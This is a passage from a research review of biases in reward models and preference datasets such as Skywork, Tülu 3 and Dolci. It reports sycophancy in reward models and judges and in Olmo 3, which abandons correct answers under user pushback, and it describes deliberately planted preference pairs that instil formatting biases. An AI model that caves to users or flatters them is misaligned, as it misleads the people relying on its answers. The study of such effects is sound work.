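| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

People share the reward models' strongest preference, which is for structure. The two disagreed on only about 13% of the pairs testing structure, compared with 39.4% across all five features. But people usually preferred the shorter version of a response, while the reward models usually preferred the longer one.

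The reward models and people disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for both jargon and vagueness. Given the rates in the table, unrelated choices would have produced disagreement on about 49% of the jargon pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). The reward models' choices on these pairs were therefore no use for predicting which version people would like.

Three proprietary LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also disagreed with people's choices, most of all on length and vagueness. They picked the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time and did worse on flattery than the reward models trained on Skywork data.

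### Traces in the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then searched 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs for the same features. When only one answer had list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten test pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

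The researchers interpret this as reward models exaggerating slight imbalances in human preferences. But ArmoRM made most of the choices that they describe as human. The data also plausibly explains only some of the biases. In the training pairs, the labels correlate with length, vagueness and sycophancy about as strongly as people's choices do in the test, so these correlations cannot easily explain why the reward models favor length and vagueness so much more than people do. ArmoRM's developers had removed the correlation between its ratings and verbosity, which may be why the Skywork pairs show no strong preference for length. The reward models could have acquired their preference for length from their base models or from some feature that the count missed.

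To repair a bias, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer over this new version. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature brought the reward models' choices much closer to people's and barely changed their RewardBench scores.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. The repair also targeted the model's preference for structure, which already matched people's. The test may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o made the training and test pairs with the same rewriting instructions. The experiment shows that a small amount of data can change these preferences, but to show that the original pairs caused them, researchers would have to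 remove those pairs and retrain from the base model.

### Biases that remain in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a reward model that the Allen Institute released with RewardBench 2, and an older one built on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a right answer expanded to almost three times the length. To test for bias against hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer and measured how much less often it scored higher than a wrong one. To test for sycophancy, they took questions for which the reward model had ranked the answers correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer.

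| Reward model | Concise right answer wins | Long right answer wins | Loss from hedging | Sides with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |

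DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer answers. On these problems, the newer models favor shorter ones and often score a wrong answer above a right but wordy one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated their data against verbosity. The direction of the bias depends on the task, however. On everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, all three Skywork models still scored longer answers to the same prompt slightly higher.

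The penalty for hedging resembles the one that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, and here it applies even when hedging would be appropriate. When two wrong answers to a mathematics problem were identical except that one was hedged, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time. Training chat models on such scores would reward them for stating their mistakes confidently.

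The reward models were also sensitive to where the right answer stood in a list of options.

### Removing a bias from inside the model

The repair that Fein and colleagues propose needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before calculating its score. The researchers average h over answers with a feature, subtract the average over answers without it, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they then remove:

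h′ = h − (p · h) p

The score no longer depends on an answer's position along p. If the reward model represents length mainly along that direction, its length bias should shrink while its other judgements remain intact.

On the long mathematics answers, the method raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.4% for the Skywork Qwen 8B model and from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute's model. The Skywork Llama model gained only 2.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The average loss from hedging almost vanished in all the newer models, but the distinction between confident and hedged right answers also weakened. Before the repair, the Skywork Llama model scored the confident version higher on essentially every mathematics problem it could solve; afterwards, it did so on only 60%. Position bias fell in some models and barely changed in others.

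The method failed for sycophancy. On one group of reasoning tasks, it reduced the Skywork Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% in cases where the model would otherwise have been wrong. Fein and colleagues conclude that the model represents agreement together with useful information.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point after the length repair. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% before the repair to 62.8% after it. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the Skywork models' results barely changed.

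### Which writing styles earn a higher score

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of a particular language model. They took 4,800 answers by 24 models to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each answer was under ten other language models. From each of the ten values, they subtracted the median of the other nine, so that a high result marks text unusually typical of that model rather than predictable in general. They then correlated these differences with the rewards given to the answers.

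| Text typical of | Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | Allen Institute Llama 8B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

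Text typical of the larger Qwen 2.5 model earns higher scores and text typical of the smallest one earns lower scores, so model family alone does not explain the pattern. The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B gives a larger advantage to the style of Qwen 2.5 7B than to the style of Llama 3.1 8B, which shows that reward models do not simply favour their own base model.

Fein and colleagues describe the correlations as contamination of the reward, but they did not hold quality constant. Qwen 2.5 7B is a newer and stronger model than Llama 2 7B, so text typical of it may be better. The effects are also small, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in how answers rank.

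Still, all five reward models favour text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B, despite different base models and training data. If developers used them to train different chat models, each would push its chat model somewhat towards that style, and avoiding Skywork would not prevent this.

### From a biased reward model to a chat model

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traces formatting bias all the way from preference pairs to a chat model. It first tests several reward models and judges on pairs that differ only in format, with 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the share of pairs in which the version with the feature won.

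| Reward model or judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| OffsetBias reward model | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |

ArmoRM, which labelled most of Skywork's pairs, almost always chose bold text. Skywork-Critic, a language model that Skywork AI trained as a judge, did so even more often. The OffsetBias model was FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove biases, yet it favoured lists more than FsfairX did. Correcting for length and a few other known biases evidently did not remove the bias towards formatting.

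Zhang and colleagues then deliberately introduced a formatting bias. They removed every UltraFeedback pair containing bold text or lists, trained one reward model on the rest, and trained another with a few added pairs in which the formatted version won. Lists won 51.0% of the time with the first model and 77.5% of the time when the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the win rate of bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%.

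To test whether the bias carried over to a chat model, the researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, then ran DPO on the answers each reward model scored highest and lowest. Training with the reward model biased towards bold text made the chat model use more bold than training with the unmodified one, and adding both biases increased both kinds of formatting. Because the starting model and prompts were the same, the planted pairs must have caused the difference.

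Repeated training strengthened the effect. In another test, with a starting model that used less formatting, one round of DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000. Further rounds on fresh answers raised it well above that level. Reinforcement learning also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO.

This is strong evidence that a format bias can pass from a few preference pairs to a chat model, at least for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The evidence that Skywork's own biases reach chat models is weaker, because Bharadwaj and colleagues and Fein and colleagues measured reward models without training chat models with them. In the closest comparison involving a bias that nobody planted, Dong and colleagues found that the reward model with the stronger length bias produced a wordier chat model.

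Tests on isolated pairs may not reliably predict the outcome either. The unmodified reward model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was almost neutral about lists, yet DPO with its scores still made the chat model use more of them. Lists may have been more common in answers that scored well for other reasons. If so, removing a reward model's direct preference for lists would not stop a chat model from learning to write them.

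## Llama and Gemma reward models: the same data on different base models

Developers can train reward models on the same Skywork pairs but start from different language models. A reward model keeps nearly all of the network it starts from, so it could also keep some of that network's biases. Researchers have tested this by comparing reward models that share training data but have different base models, mostly Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

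### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model can score any answer, even a single token. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's has about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Sorting the scores ranks the whole vocabulary, so the researchers did not have to guess in advance which words would matter.

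The search covered ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The researchers compared two of the three models from the developer of the GRM series, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, both trained on the same preference data. The Gemma version ranked "LOVE" first and placed "wonder" and "hope" near the top. The Llama version ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also high on its list. The bottom of the Gemma version's list was mostly slurs and words for violence, while the bottom of the Llama version's was mostly fragments of code.

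*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, attributes 27% of the differences in ranking among the ten reward models to the base model. The figure comes from comparing the models in pairs and measuring how well a shared base model predicts similar rankings.

That share does not measure how much of the similarity the base model causes. When Christian and colleagues added each model's RewardBench rank to the 2025 analysis, rank predicted similarity far better and the base model added little. But rank and base model are hard to separate with only ten models, because the three large Gemma models ranked 2, 3 and 5 and three Llama 3.1 models ranked 10, 11 and 12. Separating their effects requires controlled training.

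Despite their differences, the ten reward models agreed with one another more than with people. The 2025 study also had them rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the website's users agreed on about 65%. The users are not a representative sample, and the website showed them pictures, which the reward models did not get.

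The reward models share some troubling departures from the human ranking. Users placed "Black people" at about 200 on the list, while the reward models placed it at about 6,600 on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that preference data mentions minority groups disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers, so reward models learn to score the words themselves lower. If so, datasets have spread this bias across base models, but the study did not examine the training pairs.

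### Agency and communion

The 2026 study tested whether "freedom" and "love" reflect a broader difference. It used a dictionary that psychologists had built to measure two basic dimensions of human concerns. These are agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, which covers relationships with others ("love", "friends", "family"). Many entries are stems, such as "achiev", that stand for every word beginning with those letters. The researchers completed the stems by hand, because an automatic search for words beginning with "win" would also have returned "winter" and "wing". This produced 963 words, 162 of them nouns.

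The same ten reward models scored the nouns on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. On the positive questions, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. This rules out the simpler explanation that Llama reward models give agency words higher scores whatever the question.

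The differences are 0.40–0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. The two groups overlap a great deal. If the rankings followed a bell curve, agency words would rank higher in a random ranking from the Llama group than in a random one from the Gemma group about 61% of the time.

The difference is clearer at the top of the ranking, which matters most for training because reinforcement learning moves a chat model towards the highest scores. Of the ten best-scoring tokens, Gemma reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama reward models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both groups therefore ranked more communion words, such as "love", in the top ten than agency words, such as "freedom", but the number of agency words depended on the base model.

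A second dictionary, for moral concepts, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, Llama reward models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma reward models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher on both sets of questions, which looks more like a preference for the words themselves than for the values they describe.

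### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

If reward models inherit these leanings, the language models they start from should have them too. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to the agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion, with the same reversal on negative questions. This was true of both the chat models and the pretrained versions, which had no post-training, so the preference data used for the chat models cannot be the origin of the difference.

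The researchers then searched, without a word list, for the largest differences between the two models. Their method uses the same rearrangement as DPO, in which a reward equals β × log(policy/reference) plus a constant. Any two language models can serve as the policy and the reference, and the formula then gives the reward that would have turned the reference into the policy.

The plain formula has a practical flaw. Suppose one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion. The logarithm of their ratio is 6.9, far more than the 2.3 for a word that rises from 5% to 50%, yet neither model would ever write the token. The team therefore weighted each ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

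score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability in the first model and q its probability in the second. The meaningless token now scores almost zero and the real word 0.63. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the weighted score recovered all ten.

With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest. The marker for bold text scored lowest. Gemma is much more likely to begin its answer with that marker, so the two models also differed in formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

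### How much preference data narrows the gap

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and data for both. They trained one model from each base on the roughly 77,000 preference pairs in version 0.2 of the Skywork data. They trained the others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 examples from Unified Feedback, which has no overlap with the Skywork data. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on the saved copies.

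On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then remained because both models stopped shifting before it closed. Training brought their scores closer together from both sides. The Gemma reward model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama reward model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

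The amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers estimate that reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 preference pairs or more, which is more than the whole Skywork dataset.

A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the others remained after 106,000 pairs. That gap seemed to widen during training on the Skywork data, so training on the same pairs does not always bring reward models closer together.

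The two GRM models that first showed the contrast between "freedom" and "love" still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method may be responsible, because it is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text and could also preserve its leanings. The method used for the new reward models may also have helped the gap persist, because it leaves the original network unchanged and trains small additions to it. Retraining the whole network might erase more of the gap.

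All these results concern very short answers, and the training runs used a single question. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several words and found similar patterns, but neither study trained a chat model to see whether it would write more about freedom. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work on chat models in which differences between base models also shrank during preference training but did not disappear.

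### Reward models and their own base model's text

A reward model might also favour answers written by the language model it came from. Malik and colleagues tested this with reward models they had trained for RewardBench 2 from Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each reward model ranked eight answers, each from a different chat model, to each of 977 prompts. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so if the Llama reward models rank Llama's answers higher than the other reward models do, differences in answer quality cannot be the reason.

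The Llama and Gemma reward models each slightly favoured text from their own base model or a close relative. This preference remained when the researchers looked separately at the reward models trained on Tülu 3's preference mixture and those trained on Skywork's pairs. The training data had a separate effect, as models trained on the Tülu mixture ranked Tülu's answers higher than the Skywork-trained models did. The Tülu mixture includes answers written by a Tülu model, and the Allen Institute had used it to train the finished Tülu chat models.

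This is compatible with Fein and colleagues' finding that a Skywork reward model built on Llama favoured text typical of Qwen 2.5 over text typical of Llama. A Llama reward model can score Qwen's answers highest and still score Llama's answers higher than other reward models would.

### Which stereotypes reward models share

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) extended the comparison to social bias and to 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and most of the others were chat models trained with DPO, which can also score answers using DPO's implicit reward.

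One test, StereoSet, gives a sentence and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", for example, the choice is between "He came here illegally" and "He is a legal citizen". Another test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation. The table shows the published scores for five leading reward models, converted to percentages, where 50% means no preference. The last column gives downloads from Hugging Face in the 30 days to July 27, 2026.

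| Reward model | Gender stereotype wins | Job stereotype wins | Racial stereotype wins | Religious stereotype wins | "She" beats "he" | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B, version 0.2 | 64% | 58% | 43% | 40% | 27% | 77,305 |
| ArmoRM | 67% | 61% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 42,101 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 63% | 61% | 44% | 44% | 47% | 84 |
| InternLM2 7B | 52% | 48% | 33% | 33% | 60% | 634 |
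| Eurus 7B | 64% | 60% | 50% | 42% | 65% | 437 |

Four of the five reward models favour stereotypes about gender and jobs, and most disfavour those about race. All five tend to disfavour religious stereotypes, but that category has only 78 pairs, so the result is clear only for InternLM2. The Skywork model's overall score on StereoSet looks almost neutral because its opposing tendencies nearly cancel.

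Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite. The counts for jobs were the same. On race, seven models favoured the stereotype and seven avoided it. The seven that avoided it ranked highest on RewardBench.

In the pronoun test, six of the 16 models preferred male pronouns, four preferred female ones, and six showed no clear preference. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the direction of bias depends largely on the individual training run and not on the data. The models trained on Skywork's pairs make that conclusion less certain. The 8B Llama model chose "she" 27% of the time and Skywork's 27B Gemma model 37%, while INF-ORM, trained on an adapted version of the same pairs, had no clear preference. None of the three preferred female pronouns, so the data may limit the direction of the bias even if it does not determine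 its size.

Skywork trained its Llama and Gemma reward models on the same data. The two had similar preferences on race and religion. The Llama model preferred the racial stereotype 43% of the time and the religious one 40%, compared with 40% and 38% for the Gemma model. Their moral judgements differed more. In a test that pairs an action that follows a social norm with one that breaks it, the Llama model chose correctly 91% of the time and the much larger Gemma model only 65%.

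New data can also change a reward model's preference for stereotypes when the base model stays the same. ArmoRM and the debiased OffsetBias reward model both started from FsfairX. ArmoRM preferred the racial stereotype 46% of the time, and OffsetBias preferred it 30% of the time. However, OffsetBias preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 69% of pairs, possibly as a side effect of the debiasing.

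Across the 24 models with RewardBench scores, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that base-model family predicted the avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than benchmark rank did. They could not separate the effect of family from that of preference data, because developers who use newer base models also tend to train on newer, overlapping preference datasets. The shared gender stereotypes could also come from either common preference data or the web text that nearly all base models learn from. Scoring the base models before and after reward training would help distinguish the two.

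The pronoun results are also sensitive to prompt wording. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of individual choices and raised the Skywork Llama model's share of "she" choices from 27% to 39%. On StereoSet, the same kind of instruction shifted InternLM2 from avoiding stereotypes overall to mildly preferring them.

Skywork and ArmoRM, both built on Llama, account for 99% of downloads of these five reward models. Their data is also related, since ArmoRM labelled most of Skywork's pairs. Download counts include repeated and automated downloads and do not measure how many chat models people trained, but they suggest that users of open reward models often share a base-model family as well as preference data.

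### What comes from the data and what from the base model

The reward models for RewardBench 2 allow a more direct comparison, because Malik and colleagues trained several base models on each of two datasets. The table gives accuracy on four parts of the benchmark, where guessing gives 25%. "Focus" tests whether a reward model prefers an answer that stays on topic. Each row shows the best of several runs, so training settings differ slightly between rows.

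| Base model | Preference data | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | Tülu 3 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 81.1 | 62.3 |
| | Skywork | 62.9 | 93.7 | 88.0 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 63.9 |
| | Skywork | 62.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tülu 3 | 69.1 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 64.5 |
| | Skywork | 60.6 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 71.6 |

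Switching from the Tülu to the Skywork data lowered scores for factuality and raised them for focus and safety on all three base models. The switch had no consistent effect on mathematics, where the Qwen model did best with either dataset. With the Skywork data, it beat reward models ten times its size.

Reward models trained on the same pairs therefore share the preferences that the pairs address often and directly, such as when to refuse or whether an answer is on topic, even if their base models differ. The HelpSteer3 reward models and the experiment with planted formatting pairs showed that this includes preferences about length and formatting. Where the pairs provide little evidence, the base model's tendencies last longer. For example, comparing two answers about a recipe or a bug in a program rarely involves choosing between freedom and love, so the data does little to change how a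 reward model ranks those words. Mathematical ability also comes largely from the base model, as does a slight preference for the base model's own style.

A base model's bias can affect a chat model twice because, as Christian and colleagues point out, both the starting model and the reward model can carry bias from pretraining. Suppose two chat models start out differing by 1 in their log-odds of praising freedom over love. Full training against one shared reward model leaves that gap at 1. But suppose each developer builds a reward model from its own base model, and the two reward models differ by 0.5 points in the same direction on that choice. At β = 0.5, the gap then grows to 2. For example, probabilities of 62% and 38% would become 73% and 27%.

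Malik and colleagues recommend this second arrangement for reinforcement learning. Developers who follow the advice and reuse a public dataset would give their models its preferences about safety and format while reinforcing the differences between their base models. Using a finished Llama reward model to choose among a Gemma model's answers would carry some of Llama's preferences into Gemma. Reusing the dataset rather than the reward model therefore leaves more variety between model families, provided that the base models do not become more alike.

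## Tülu 3 and Dolci: tracing model behaviour back to preference pairs

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made both the Tülu 3 mixture, the strongest of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues compared, and Dolci, the preference dataset used to train Olmo 3. Ai2 publishes the pairs, the training recipe and a copy of the model after each stage, so outside researchers can remove some of the pairs, repeat the training and see which behaviours disappear. The evidence on Ai2's datasets extends to finished chat models, whereas most of the evidence on Skywork's data is limited to reward models.

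### How Ai2 built the Tülu 3 mixture

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an updated version of UltraFeedback's method. Four models drawn at random from a pool answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers on UltraFeedback's four criteria. Ai2 then made preference pairs from the mean ratings, much as Argilla had for Notus.

The pool contained 22 outside models, including several sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. GPT-4o was also in the pool, so it could end up rating its own answers. For some prompts, Ai2 added an answer from the Tülu 3 SFT model it was about to train. These on-policy pairs improved benchmark results, but they make up only 7% of the mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model.

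| Source of the prompts | Pairs in the 8B mixture |
|---|---|
| Prompts already used for SFT | 116,355 (19,444 of them on-policy) |
| Older SFT prompts with added constraints | 65,530 |
| UltraFeedback, without TruthfulQA | 41,635 |
| WildChat (real ChatGPT conversations) | 27,999 |
| Synthetic prompts with constraints | 19,890 |
| Total | 271,409 |

About 35% of the pairs use prompts with explicit constraints, such as a word limit. Ai2 made the pairs for the synthetic prompts without ratings. GPT-4o loosened one constraint in a prompt, and an answer to the loosened version became the rejected answer to the original. The UltraFeedback prompts have new answers and ratings, so this part of the mixture contains none of GPT-4's original judgements.

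Ai2 also tested whether the choice of judge mattered. It had five LLM judges label the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Developers who use judges from different companies may therefore end up with similar models, though benchmark averages would not show differences in tone or values.

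New answers to old prompts made a larger difference. When Ai2 ran the prompts from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and a third dataset through its own pipeline, the new pairs beat the original ones in each case. Because the answers were also newer, the HelpSteer2 result doesn't show that GPT-4o judges better than the people who labelled the original pairs. Training on six times as many UltraFeedback pairs, made from the same answers to the same 64,000 prompts, gave about the same average score.

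### Delta learning and the make-up of Dolci

Half of Dolci comes from a method that uses no judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when the better one is weak. A developer can therefore have a large model write every chosen answer and a small model from the same family write every rejected one, without checking which answer is better in each pair. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that for Dolci, Ai2 used two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3 32B (32 billion parameters) and Qwen3 0.6B (0.6 billion).

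The sizes in the table come from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

| Part of Dolci | Pairs | Who wrote the answers | How one became the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta pairs | 125,000 | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | The larger model always wins |
| Judged pairs | 125,000 | 23 open models | GPT-4.1 decides |
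| Longer conversations | 10,000 | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, or the two Qwen3 models | The stronger model always wins |

A short calculation shows what delta pairs reward. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. Given two answers y₁ and y₂, one from each model, the probability that C wrote y₁ is

C(y₁)R(y₂) / (C(y₁)R(y₂) + C(y₂)R(y₁))

where C(y) and R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. Dividing top and bottom by R(y₁)R(y₂) produces the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward

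r(y) = log(C(y) / R(y))

Blank and colleagues use the same reward in their analysis. Putting it into the formula for the best policy gives

policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × (C(y) / R(y))^(1/β)

An answer becomes more probable whenever the larger model is more likely than the smaller one to write it, whatever the reason. Correct answers become more probable because the larger model makes fewer mistakes, but so do answers that share its formatting, length and manner towards the user.

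Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single superficial feature predicts the label. If the larger model uses the feature in a share p of its answers and the smaller model in a share q, then a rule that looks only at this feature finds the chosen answer with accuracy

½ + ½ × |p − q|

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the rule "pick the answer with bold text" is right 75% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip. Collecting more pairs doesn't weaken the rule, because the same two models write all of them. With a large pool of models, the rule is right less often, because models that often use bold text supply chosen answers for some prompts and rejected answers for others.

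Answers from real pairs of models differ a good deal in length and formatting. Qwen3 32B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 81% of cases, whereas the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one in 55% of cases in an older, judged Ai2 mixture. Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on formatting alone, without length or content. On school mathematics problems, it ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

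*Olmo 3* reports that Ai2 tried to address the length problem in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data by keeping only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter does not limit differences in formatting or tone.

Curci and colleagues then replaced the answers in the judged mixture with answers from one pair of models at a time and trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each version. The original mixture raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. With single pairs, models learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more easily during training, which suggests they were relying on superficial cues. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge gave better averages than single pairs for three of the four models tested, but the results were still well below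 those of the judged mixture. These experiments used delta pairs alone, whereas Ai2 combined them with judged pairs for Olmo 3 and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

Other developers have reused both the data and the method. Hugging Face used Tülu 3's pairs to train the non-reasoning mode of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model released in July 2025. For the reasoning mode, Hugging Face made its own delta pairs with the same two Qwen3 models used for Dolci. Most of UltraMix's pairs come from Tülu 3, and some of the reward models for RewardBench 2 were also trained on Tülu 3's pairs.

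### How neutral pairs made Olmo 3 give in to users

Olmo 3 tends to abandon correct answers when a user objects, a habit that Blank and colleagues traced to the delta pairs. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They then challenged each answer with one of 11 user messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

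| Preference data for the 7B Olmo 3 model | Gives in to the user |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12% |
| All of Dolci | 32% |
| Delta pairs only | 35% |
| Delta pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase. Reversing the labels on the delta pairs almost eliminated the habit, even though the prompts and answers stayed the same. The cause must therefore be the contrast between the two models' answers. Copying the larger model's text matters less, since SFT on Dolci's chosen answers also produced less than half of the increase. Six alternatives to DPO that also contrast two kinds of answer raised the rate at least as much as DPO.

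Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. To see whether this gap explained the result, Blank and colleagues generated new answers to the delta prompts with nine models from three families and trained 15 versions of Olmo 3. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Larger models tend to give in more often, so the usual way of choosing teachers for delta learning also makes the trained models more likely to give in.

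Only 4% of Dolci's pairs involve more than one turn, and a search found just 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, both answers comply with a reasonable request. An LLM judge found that Dolci's chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than its rejected answers (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the pairs one by one would expect training on them to make a model less compliant.

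The result also held for a second model, Tülu 3 8B. Ai2's preference training had slightly lowered the rate, but when Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts and replaced the answers with those of the two Qwen3 models, preference training more than doubled it. They tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and only on factual questions. SmolLM3's reasoning mode was also trained on answers from those two Qwen3 models and could have acquired the same tendency, but the study did not include it.

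### Predicting what a model will learn

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, has tried to predict such changes before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts with Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on Ai2's data. The researchers ran Dolci's pairs through this model and used a sparse autoencoder to express its internal activity as about 65,000 features. They grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, each standing roughly for a concept such as refusal or a formatting style.

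For each pair and each cluster, they calculated

(features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the cluster

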